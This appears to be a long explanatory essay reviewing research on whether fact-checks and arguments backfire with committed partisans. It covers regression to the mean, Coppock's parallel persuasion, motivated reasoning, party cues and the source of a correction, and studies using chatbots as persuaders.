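The belief of people who first answered 2 seems to rise by 1.6 points, to an average of 3.6, although nobody has corrected them, because some of them had given an unusually low answer that day. If they instead read a correction that lowers belief by 1 point, they will average 2.6 the second time. A researcher who looks only at people who received the correction will see belief in the myth rise from 2 to 2.6 and may conclude that the correction backfired. Comparing them with similar people who saw no correction shows that it lowered belief from 3.6 to 2.6.

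At the top of the scale, the same mistake makes the correction look better than it is:

| First score | Second score without correction | Second score with correction | Apparent change | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | +0.6 | −1 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.4 | −2.6 | −1 |

This matters for committed partisans, who often start near the top of the scale. Suppose people who first answered 10 would average 8.4 the second time without a correction, and the correction makes them believe the myth 1 point more. They will average 9.4, so the backfire will look like a small success. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison can therefore show a false backfire among doubters and miss a real one among believers.

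Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested how much reliability matters in practice. In two experiments, 388 and 532 participants rated their belief in 21 false claims, mixed with true ones, and rated them again three weeks later. One group read a correction straight after first rating each false claim, and the other group read no corrections.

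The researchers counted how often someone's belief in a false claim rose by at least two points on an 11-point scale. In the first experiment, this happened in about 13% of cases after a correction, compared with about 24% in the group that received no corrections. The second experiment had the same pattern, and these increases were not significantly more common with a correction than without one for any single claim in either experiment.

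Belief rose after a correction far more often for some claims than for others. These rises were much more common for claims that people rated inconsistently (the correlations between the reliability of a claim's ratings and how often belief in it rose were −0.61 and −0.73). A claim's perceived importance made no detectable difference. Corrections of claims that people believed strongly at the start were, if anything, less likely to seem to backfire. Regression toward the mean would produce this pattern, whereas the motivated reasoning account predicts the opposite.

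Low reliability can mean that the question is badly written or that people have no settled belief. One of the claims was about whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mainly of meat, and few Americans can have had a firm view on that. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also found that correcting unfamiliar claims seemed to backfire more often, but these were largely the same claims that people rated inconsistently, so 21 claims were too few to tell whether unfamiliarity or unreliable ratings explained the result.

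Regression toward the mean does not explain the Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler compared two randomly chosen groups at a single moment, and regression should affect both equally. A noisy question can still produce a large difference between small groups by chance. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, which made up only half of the measures they examined.

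### Hostile arguments and opposing accounts

Defenders of the polarisation theory could object that most experiments use topics their participants don't care about enough. Velez and Liu addressed this by asking people which political issue mattered most to them, then having GPT-3, a language model, write arguments against each person's position.

Participants in the first experiment were on average 97% certain of their position, but short arguments for and against it did not harden their views. In the third experiment, participants who read a paragraph that passionately disagreed with them held their positions about half a point less strongly, on a seven-point scale, than those who read unrelated text. The two groups were about equally certain.

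In the last two experiments, some participants read abusive attacks on their views. One person who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and devalued the sacrifices of people who had paid for their education. People who read these attacks took more extreme positions than people who read unrelated text. The final experiment also tested a milder argument, which did not have this effect.

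These experiments are good evidence that an argument can push people the wrong way, but the hostility seems to have caused the harm. The researchers measured attitudes and did not test whether an insult makes anyone believe a false factual claim more. Someone who calls an opponent's slogan idiotic before correcting the facts in it is adding that kind of hostility.

Another contrary result comes from an experiment on Twitter. Bail and colleagues reported in 2018 that Republicans who followed an account passing on messages from opposing politicians and commentators moved further away from the other side's views. Democrats showed no reliable change. This is a reason to doubt that more exposure to the other side will automatically reduce polarisation. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of correcting a particular false claim, because the experiment measured general political attitudes,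 and participants could not reply to the account and had no relationship with the people behind it.

### Why false beliefs last anyway

Many debunked claims survive, which may seem odd if corrections usually help. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Backfire would explain this neatly, but Nyhan complains that journalists and other researchers adopted the idea with far more confidence than his and Reifler's five experiments justified.

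In his 2021 reassessment, Brendan Nyhan calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and offers other explanations for why false beliefs persist. He argues that corrections seldom reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. He adds that the effect of a correction often fades, while politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the claim. When Barack Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level.

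If he is right, a correction hasn't necessarily backfired when a friend repeats the claim a year later. She may have accepted the correction at the time and then heard the claim from her own side fifty more times. The sensible response is to correct her again, whereas a real backfire would be a reason to stop.

### What would show a real backfire

If Ray hears the burglary figures and repeats "Lock them up" more loudly, his neighbour may feel that citing them made things worse. But the neighbour can't tell, because he doesn't know what Ray would have said without the figures. Ray may also be annoyed without having changed his beliefs about burglary.

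Researchers need the right comparison to detect this risk. Wittenberg and Berinsky point out that most experiments compare people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw only the false claim. Suppose average belief in a rumour is 3 out of 10 among people who hear nothing, 5 among those who hear the rumour, and 4 among those who hear the rumour and a correction. The correction helps people who would have heard the rumour anyway. But a speaker who denies the rumour to an audience that hadn't heard it leaves them believing it more than if he had said nothing.

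Swire-Thompson and colleagues checked this possibility by comparing corrected participants' ratings after three weeks with the other group's first ratings, made before any repetition. The corrected participants still believed the false claims much less. The researchers advise leaving largely unknown myths alone, mainly because so few people believe them that the effort is better spent elsewhere.

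In a convincing study, researchers would also name the group in which they expect a backfire before collecting any data, because anyone who checks enough small groups will eventually find one in which the correction seemed to backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that, as far as they know, every backfire linked to people's worldview has been found in a subgroup, and that the type of subgroup has varied between studies. For example, after their second Iraq correction worked, Nyhan and Reifler looked separately at participants who called Iraq the country's most important problem. The correction seemed to fail among conservatives in that group, but there were only eight of them.

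Researchers need nearly 400 committed partisans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 40% to 50%. They should ask several questions about the same belief, so that one ambiguous question doesn't determine the result, and repeat the experiment with new people. They should also question participants again some weeks later, because Wittenberg and Berinsky suggest that some backfires may appear only after a delay.

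If corrections do strengthen false beliefs, researchers are most likely to find the effect in angry exchanges, denials from speakers the audience distrusts, and corrections from the opposing party. Guess and Coppock suspected that evidence might drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other, but their experiments used calm summaries of academic studies and so did not test this.

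## How far facts and arguments move committed partisans

A single article or video typically changes political attitudes by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. This estimate comes from *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book draft by Coppock (2021), the political scientist who ran the death penalty and gun law experiments with Guess. Corrections of false factual beliefs often have larger effects, but a partisan who accepts a correction may keep the rest of her views.

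### Parallel persuasion

Coppock's main claim is that groups which start far apart respond to an argument in the same direction and by similar amounts. He calls this persuasion in parallel, because the two groups' opinions form parallel lines on a graph. Suppose 80% of committed left-wing voters and 30% of committed right-wing voters support free school lunches for all children. In an invented experiment, some of them read an argument against the policy, some read nothing and some read an argument for it:

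| Support for free lunches | Argument against | No argument | Argument for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Right-wing voters | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Gap | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points |

Each argument moves both groups by 5 percentage points, so the gap stays the same. Someone who argued for free lunches with 100 of the right-wing voters would end up with 35 supporters instead of 30. The other 65 would still disagree with her, and she could easily conclude that right-wing voters don't listen.

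Coppock introduces the idea with an experiment in which he and two colleagues gave some participants a 1,000-word newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%. All participants then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The researchers ran the experiment on 860 people recruited online and on 518 policy professionals, such as political staff, journalists and lawyers. The table shows how much higher the article's readers rated the flat tax than the other participants did.

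| Participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited online | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

All four groups moved toward the senator's position, although the smallest change is hard to distinguish from zero. But "parallel" overstates how similar the changes were. Among the people recruited online, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Republicans already liked the flat tax more than Democrats did, by just over a point, so the article widened the gap to more than a point and a half. The senator's party may have helped him persuade Republicans, though Coppock thinks the senator's arguments caused most of the change.

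Coppock concedes that effects differ in size between groups, but says the differences rarely matter politically. No group in any of his experiments moved in the opposite direction to the information it received. In 20 earlier survey experiments, reported in his dissertation (Coppock 2016), people's views also shifted slightly in the direction of the information, whatever their ideology or initial beliefs.

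Many of these comparisons are between Republicans and Democrats in general, including some who care little about their party. The policy professionals probably more closely resemble the committed partisans one meets in an argument about tax. Their views moved about half as far as those of the people recruited online, though the estimates are too uncertain to show that professionals in general are harder to persuade.

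### How the parties can still move apart

The gap between the parties' opinions can change even under parallel persuasion, because people choose much of what they read. If the left-wing voters in the example hear only the argument for free lunches and the right-wing voters hear only the argument against, support will be 85% on the left and 25% on the right. The gap will grow from 50 points to 60, even though everyone responds to arguments in the same way.

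Several political scientists raised this point in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion of the finished book. Diana Mutz asked how the two sides could ever reach a consensus if their views only move in parallel. John Sides objected that survey experiments force people to read the information, while polls outside those experiments show that the parties have moved apart on many issues. Party cues, which Coppock deliberately leaves out of his claim, may partly explain that divergence.

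Polls give some support to both views. Coppock reports that between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 groups of Americans that the Pew Research Center tracked, including Republicans and white evangelical Protestants. It rose by 30 percentage points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, but the Republican increase was larger relative to where each party started (90%, compared with 70%). Whether the two parties moved "equally" therefore depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or relative to initial support.

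Republicans and Democrats held almost identical average views on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. Arguments may have pushed them apart, but the parties could also have separated without anyone changing their mind about abortion, if opponents of abortion joined the Republicans and supporters of abortion rights joined the Democrats. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using polls that question different people each year, which is why Coppock relies on experiments.

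### Do corrections of science misinformation fail?

In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change were on average unsuccessful. Most political arguments are harder to win, because they have to change more than a belief about a fact.

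In 2025 Butler and colleagues objected in *Nature Human Behaviour* that this finding came from "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types". Chan and Albarracín defended their method in the journal's December issue (2025, *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*), but said they had never claimed that corrections have no effect. In their data, corrections reduced belief in false claims by an average *d* of 0.39. This means that about 61 times in 100, a randomly chosen person who saw a correction would believe the claim less than a randomly chosen one who didn't.

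The rumour in the previous section shows how the same data can support both conclusions. Average belief was 3 out of 10 without the rumour, 5 with it and 4 after a correction. The correction effect is the reduction in belief that the correction achieved:

5 − 4 = 1.

The persistence effect is the extra belief that remains despite the correction:

4 − 3 = 1.

Chan and Albarracín's main measure, which they call the debunking effect, combines the two by counting correction as positive and persistence as negative. If both get equal weight, the average here is zero. The table shows the result for corrections that work better or worse than this one:

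| Belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 |

A combined score of zero therefore means the correction undid half of the rumour's effect. In the first row, the correction lowered belief from 5 to 4.5, so the negative score is not a backfire in the usual sense, although Chan and Albarracín describe negative scores that way. The combined estimate in the 2023 meta-analysis was 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero.

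Someone deciding whether to correct a friend needs to know the correction effect, while someone deciding how hard to try to stop a rumour from spreading needs to know how much of it survives correction. The combined score is harder to use because it depends partly on which kind of experiment researchers happened to run. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, while 45% measured only correction and 27% only persistence. If researchers ran 100 more that measured only persistence, the combined score would fall even if corrections worked as well as before.

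Chan and Albarracín combined them because the published record seemed to be missing both studies in which corrections achieved little and studies in which little misinformation persisted. The combined results looked more balanced. But two opposite biases may not cancel exactly, and the missing studies are mainly a reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high.

The estimate for science is lower than others. In an earlier meta-analysis that was not limited to science, Chan and colleagues put the effect of corrections at between 1.14 and 1.33, and in 2018 Walter and Murphy found an effect equivalent to about 0.75 in theirs. Albarracín and a co-author note that people often already have beliefs about scientific subjects before a study begins. A committed partisan will usually have heard a disputed claim many times, so the estimate for science is probably the better guide to how she will respond to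 a correction. Even that may be too optimistic, because Albarracín and colleagues also report that corrections of scientific claims do particularly poorly on politically polarised subjects.

### Visitors to a climate website

Most experiments show corrections to people who didn't ask for them. Skeptical Science, a website founded by the researcher John Cook, has more than 250 rebuttals of climate myths, and many readers find them through Google. In *Quantifying the Impact of Skeptical Science Rebuttals in Reducing Climate Misperceptions*, published in Geoscience Communication in 2026, Cook, Winkler and colleagues asked such readers to rate a single statement on a six-point scale. The statement, chosen at random, was either a climate fact or a myth. Readers who scrolled to the end of the rebuttal rated it again.

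The site invited 858,016 visitors to take part, and 6,261 answered both questions. Nearly half of them gave the most accurate answer possible before reading anything. Agreement with myths fell after people read the rebuttals, but so did agreement with facts, and the overall improvement in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

Visitors who were most mistaken at the start improved the most. Of those who began on the inaccurate half of the scale, 7.2% finished on the accurate half. Cook and colleagues conclude that the site is useful to people who disagree with climate science but are open to new information.

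Regression toward the mean could have produced those gains without any persuasion. Suppose 300 of 1,000 visitors agree with a myth, 280 because they believe it and 20 because they misread the statement. If those 20 read it correctly the second time, 6.7% of the 300 who first agreed will appear to have changed their minds.

The real share of mistakes may be much lower. Half the visitors spent about a minute or less on the page, so many would have remembered and repeated their first answer. The study had no control group that could settle the question. In any case, the correlation between starting accuracy and improvement was weak (−0.1), although Cook and colleagues call it strong.

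Visitors became more accurate about myths and less accurate about facts. Regression toward the mean doesn't easily explain this difference, because visitors were randomly assigned to see a myth or a fact. Reading a rebuttal may have made them more likely to disagree with whatever statement they saw. Part of the apparent success against myths would then reflect general suspicion, which doesn't help people work out what is true.

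One of the least successful rebuttals answered the myth "it's cooling" with little more than "it's warming". Two others addressed the argument that carbon dioxide levels were much higher in the distant past, but omitted the fact that the sun was cooler then. The most successful included a clear statement that the harms of warming far outweigh its benefits. Cook and colleagues infer that a rebuttal should supply a fact to replace the myth. A referee of the 2025 preprint objected in a published review that visitors had never said why they found a rebuttal unconvincing. The inference is based on six rebuttals that the researchers examined after seeing the results, so it is only a sensible guess, though following it would at least discourage people from answering one slogan with another.

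### Accepting a fact-check without changing sides

Even a correction that works may leave political support unchanged. In a study by Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, published in 2020, a fact-check of Trump's claim about crime made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but had no detectable effect on their opinion of him.

One false statement is usually a small part of a judgment about a politician, so a supporter who barely changes her overall opinion after a fact-check isn't necessarily being stubborn. For example, a supporter might score a senator from 0 to 10 on each of ten things she cares about, such as taxes, schools and honesty, and average the scores. If a fact-check persuades her to lower the honesty score from 7 to 5, her overall rating falls by 0.2 points, which an ordinary survey could easily miss. If she already assumed that all politicians exaggerate, she may not lower even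 the honesty score.

A partisan also has to compare her candidate with his opponent. A supporter of the left may learn that her candidate overstated the number of people without health insurance, accept the correct figure, and still prefer him to an opponent who wants to cut public health spending. To change her vote, someone would have to show that the true figure makes the candidate's health policy worse, or that he lies more than his opponent does.

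Evidence about a policy's effects is more likely to change attitudes. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, evidence about whether the death penalty deters murder also changed support for it, though less among opponents, many of whom presumably object to it for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

### When partisans argue against the evidence

These results seem hard to reconcile with how partisans behave when they read something unwelcome. The best-known study of that behaviour is *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006). In two experiments, 126 and 136 students at an American university read four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action, taken from real political groups and parties. The researchers told them to put their feelings aside and rate how strong each argument was.

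Students with strong views still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Both they and the most politically knowledgeable students spent roughly 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When asked to write down their thoughts, students mostly criticized those arguments. In a separate task, students chose which arguments to read from a board that showed only who had made each one. The most knowledgeable third chose sources on their own side 70–75% of the time.

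Taber and Lodge also found that the students with the strongest views and the most knowledge became more extreme. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes were on average 27% more extreme afterwards. If committed partisans generally respond to balanced arguments this way, parallel persuasion does not hold for the people who matter most here.

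Coppock accepts that people criticise and avoid unwelcome arguments, but doesn't accept that this polarised the students. In the task with the board, students mostly read their own side's arguments, so they may have been persuaded by what they read. This is a good objection to that task, but it doesn't apply to the rating task, in which everyone read the same eight arguments and attitudes also hardened. Coppock has to rely there on a second objection, that there was no control group. Answering the same questions again may have led students to respond more decisively, whatever they had read in between. The groups that became more extreme were also small, with about 40 students each.

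Whether the criticism shows motivated reasoning is a separate dispute. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that common experiments cannot show that it does. In one type, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary which side its conclusion favours. If partisans rate the study as worse when the conclusion is unwelcome, the researchers infer that political loyalty distorted their judgment. But an unwelcome conclusion usually also conflicts with what a person already believes, and people are more sceptical of surprising results even when the subject has nothing to do with politics.

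Coppock gives an example with numbers. A climate sceptic thinks only 5% of studies are good. She believes that a good study has a 1% chance of finding that the climate is warming, because she thinks it isn't, while a bad study has a 95% chance. She then reads a study that finds warming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that it is a good study:

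(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,800.

If the study had found no warming, the same calculation would put the chance at 51%. She will naturally spend more time criticising the first study. Her starting beliefs are badly wrong, but she could reason this way without wanting to protect them. Taber and Lodge partly anticipated this reply. They acknowledged that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article, because a carefully considered view may deserve more trust than a political opponent's claim.

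People can also criticize evidence harshly and still change their minds. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Even so, they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

Tappin and his colleagues tested how people revise political beliefs in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020). Participants judged how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, then saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew would be right two times out of three. By Bayes' rule, seeing "TRUE" should raise a 20% estimate to 33% and an 80% estimate to 89%, so two people who start with those estimates should both become more confident in the statement but still disagree about how likely it is.

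People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to this standard, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased. Taber and Lodge's theory suggests instead that clever partisans should depart furthest from it, because they are best at finding objections. But the experiment may have left out the conditions in which cleverness does harm, since a single word from a computer gives people much less to object to than a paragraph from the National Rifle Association.

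None of this proves that partisans reason fairly. The climate sceptic may have acquired her starting beliefs through years of wishful thinking. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows, in a mathematical model, that for every person whose wishes influence her beliefs, there is an unbiased person with different starting beliefs who would respond to any evidence in exactly the same way. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same report therefore can't reveal whether either of them is biased.

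Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested whether party loyalty distorts reasoning by changing the order in which people received information. A person who reasons without bias should reach the same conclusion whichever piece she reads first. In their first experiment, Americans read reasons for or against real ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported each proposal. If loyalty distorted their reasoning, learning about the politicians first should have changed how they read the reasons, but it made no detectable difference.

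In the second experiment, the researchers left the parties out and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When people knew their side before they started reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed what people took from the same information.

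This suggests that an arguer should show a friend the burglary figures before asking her to defend a position on sentencing. It may be too late to do this with a committed partisan, who probably chose her side years ago. But the arguer can still avoid opening with a challenge that makes her start preparing her case before she looks at the figures.

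## How the speaker's side changes the effect

Ray may be less willing to accept the burglary figures if he knows his neighbour votes for the other party. Partisans generally respond better to corrections and criticism from their own side, although an opponent's correction can still help. Someone deciding whether to argue should therefore consider how the listener sees her, as well as what she says.

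### Fact-checks from allies and opponents

Reinero, Harris and colleagues compared fact-checks from the two sides in a 2023 preprint, *Partisans Are More Likely to Entrench Their Beliefs in Misinformation*, which reports three experiments with 1,217 participants in total. According to Nieman Lab, a news site about journalism, each participant read a tweet containing a false claim and rated how much they believed it, then read a tweet from someone else correcting the claim and rated their belief again. The experiments differed mainly in whose names appeared on the tweets.

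| Who seemed to be tweeting | Average fall in belief after the correction (100-point scale) | Effect of party compared with effect of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Famous politicians, such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump | 3.7 points | 12 times as large |
| Lesser-known party figures | 9.3 points | 3 times as large |
| Ordinary Twitter users | 5.9 points | 5 times as large |

People believed a false claim more when it came from their own side. Across all three experiments, this effect of party was about five times as large as the effect of a correction. For example, if a correction lowers someone's belief by 6 points out of 100, hearing the claim from an ally instead of an opponent would raise it by about 30. If her belief is 40 when an opponent makes the claim, it would be about 70 when an ally makes it, and still about 64 after the correction.

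Reinero and colleagues suggest that party identity may lead people to change their beliefs irrationally. The ratio alone doesn't show this, because people can have good reasons to trust some sources more than others, and a single tweet gives them little reason to stop trusting a source.

Belief in the false claim fell after about half of the corrections, stayed the same after a quarter and rose after another quarter. Belief was 52% more likely to rise when the correction came from the opposing party. It was 93% more likely to rise when the speakers were famous politicians, but in that experiment politicians only corrected members of the other party. A Democrat who saw a Republican's correction was therefore always seeing a fellow Democrat corrected. She may have resisted because of who made the correction or because she was attached to the claim. The other two experiments included corrections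 from allies, opponents and neutral sources, so they are better evidence of the speaker's effect.

### Why this does not revive the backfire effect

Duke, who co-wrote the preprint, argues in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that corrections lower belief on average but still backfire for some people, especially when an opponent makes them. This is her explanation for how a quarter of beliefs could harden when the large studies described earlier found almost no backfire.

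That may be right, but everyone in these experiments read a correction, so we can't tell how many ratings would have risen without one. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' first experiment, belief rose noticeably in about 24% of cases without any correction, though the three-week wait between ratings probably made those answers less consistent.

Random variation alone can't explain the difference between ratings after allies' and opponents' corrections, because it should affect both alike. But it can if opponents' corrections are also less effective on average. Suppose individual changes in belief follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, and an ally's correction lowers belief by 9 points on average while an opponent's lowers it by 5. About 23% of ratings will then rise after the ally's correction and 34% after the opponent's. A rise is about 50% more likely after the opponent's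 correction, even though both corrections lowered belief on average and nobody reacted against the opponent.

In these experiments, the evidence that opponents' corrections do harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are less effective. The difference may matter most for committed partisans. People with more extreme ideologies were slightly less likely to harden overall, because they responded better to corrections from allies. The passage Nieman Lab quotes from the preprint supports nearly the opposite of its conclusion that hard-core ideologues don't listen even to their own side.

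### Why a party cue can shift opinion without blocking an argument

A listener can also learn that her own party's leader disagrees with an argument, whoever is making it. Tappin and Hewitt write in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have found that such party cues influence opinions on policy. According to one theory, these cues trigger loyalty, which makes partisans ignore arguments against the leader's position.

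Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested that theory in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. Each person gave opinions on five of 24 policy issues (Rand and Tappin, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). Before answering, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that waterboarding, a form of torture that Trump had defended, rarely produced reliable intelligence.

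The leader's position often moved opinions more than the argument did. Yet the argument had a similar effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it. These invented averages show how both can be true:

| Trump voters' support for waterboarding (1–7) | Not told Trump's view | Told that Trump supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Argument against | 4.6 | 5.2 |

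The cue raises support by 0.6 points and the argument lowers it by 0.4, whether the voter encounters one or both. A voter who encounters both ends up at 5.2, compared with 5.6 if she had encountered only the cue. If loyalty had blocked the argument, the figure at the bottom right would be close to 5.6. But because 5.2 is still above the 5.0 she would have given with neither, someone arguing with her could easily think that his argument had failed or even backfired.

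A cue and an argument can be separate reasons for a view, so the cue doesn't have to block the argument. A voter who usually agrees with Trump has some reason to support waterboarding when she learns that he does. But his support gives her no particular reason to doubt the evidence that waterboarding produces unreliable intelligence. The cue would block that argument only if it made her distrust the evidence or stop thinking about it.

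The experiment shows that a cue doesn't usually stop people from responding to an argument. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) independently checked the analysis and confirmed the results. The university's press release, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), attributes the influence of cues to the useful information they contain rather than to blind loyalty. The experiment doesn't establish that, because voters who added 0.6 points purely out of loyalty to Trump would produce the same table.

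The researchers acknowledged that participants learned their leader's position without the justifications that partisan media often supply. Those justifications could make a large difference. Ray can still accept that burglary has fallen if his party leader says only that he wants longer sentences. But a leader who says that the police are faking their figures gives Ray a reason to reject the evidence itself.

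### Republicans and the Epstein files

A party leader rarely takes an important position that most of his supporters dislike, which makes it hard to test how far they will follow him. In 2025 Trump took such a position by opposing the release of government files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who ran a sex-trafficking network. About two-thirds of Republicans wanted the files released. Love Christensen and Mattias Agerberg ran two survey experiments on the dispute that September and October, before Trump agreed in November to release the files. They published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

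Dolan (2026), in *Criticism from Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan cut Trump's sway over Republicans*, reports that criticism from Democratic lawmakers did not reduce Trump's influence on Republicans' opinions. Counterarguments from Carlson and Rogan, two media figures who had endorsed Trump, roughly halved that influence and also lowered his approval ratings. For example, if learning Trump's position alone lowered Republicans' support for releasing the files by 10 percentage points, also reading the two men's objections would reduce the drop to about 5 points.

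Democrats were in an unusually weak position to make this argument. Trump had called the demands for transparency a "hoax started by the Democrats", so their criticism fitted his account of the dispute. Carlson and Rogan were much harder to dismiss that way. They also had an easier task, because they were defending a view that most Republicans already held. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have persuaded Republicans to accept something unwelcome, such as a tax rise.

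The experiments tested supporters of one leader in one dispute, so they don't show that Republicans are especially deferential. Democrats might respond similarly if a Democratic president broke a popular promise and drew criticism first from the Republican Party and then from progressive broadcasters.

On more ordinary subjects, the speaker's party seems to affect trust more than opinion. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment about reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a Republican speaker 1.03 points more than a Democratic one, but their support for the policy was only 0.37 points higher when the speaker was Republican. Among Democrats, the speaker's party changed trust by 1.26 points and support by 0.41.

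### When listeners think the speaker is biased

People may also discount a speaker because someone has told them he is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans, who each discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. The six misconceptions included some popular on the left, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and some popular on the right, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. All participants believed the misconception they discussed at least moderately, and ChatGPT always had the same instructions to argue truthfully for the view of most academic economists.

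Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training material leaned toward the other party. The strongest version added true information about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Others read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, or read nothing.

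Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the reduction in persuasion was

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%.

Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. Suggesting that the speaker favoured the other party reduced persuasion, but the general warning about bias made no detectable difference. This is mildly encouraging for an arguer who wants to admit that she could be wrong.

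The 28% may be too low. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a misconception, so regression toward the mean probably caused part of the fall in both groups. If it caused 0.3 points of the fall in each group, the conversation itself lowered agreement by 0.90 points without the warning and 0.56 with it. The warning would then have reduced the effect by 38%, though the difference between the groups would still be 0.34 points.

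People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, as one would expect if the warning had made them defend their side. An opponent who argues at length may therefore be thinking about the argument and may still change her mind somewhat. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between Republicans and Democrats.

### Surprising agreement and disagreement

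Partisans usually expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this expectation is wrong. Each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue, described their position, and discussed the issue with a chatbot. The chatbot played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. This let the researchers vary party and opinion separately, which is difficult with real partisans.

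The table compares the two surprising conversations with one in which an ally agreed. The first results column shows the change in the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and how warmly they felt toward the other. That gap had averaged 47.5 points.

| Chatbot's role | Gap in warmth between parties | Perceived disagreement between parties on the issue (0–100) | Satisfaction with the conversation (1–5) |
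|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 | −0.28 |
| Ally who disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.80 |

Talking with an opponent who agreed with them mostly made people warmer toward the other party, while talking with an ally who disagreed mostly made them cooler toward their own. Cooling toward one's own party narrows the gap between feelings toward the two parties, but it isn't an obvious improvement. Neither conversation detectably moderated people's positions on the issue. Among the 1,627 participants questioned again at least four weeks later, the effects on warmth had disappeared.

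This result qualifies those about Carlson and Rogan, because disagreement from an ally doesn't always persuade people and can be unpleasant to hear. But participants had chosen an issue that mattered to them, and the ally was a chatbot playing a role. A friend of many years might be more persuasive.

An opponent can apply this finding by mentioning any real agreement. A left-wing voter who thinks burglars should sometimes go to prison could tell Ray so before they discuss how long sentences should be. Ray may then like her party a little better, though Kim and colleagues didn't test whether he would be easier to persuade about anything else.

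### Choosing who should speak

Speaking for oneself is a reasonable choice when the dispute is about a fact and the evidence comes from a source that both sides accept. Ray can accept the police figures his neighbour shows him without trusting the neighbour's politics. The neighbour also has an advantage over a politician, because people feel less hostile toward the other party's ordinary supporters than toward its politicians, as one of the researchers explains in Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025). In the same research, people were least persuasive when they emphasised how much they knew about politics. The neighbour should therefore show Ray the figures without mentioning that he has followed crime policy for twenty years.

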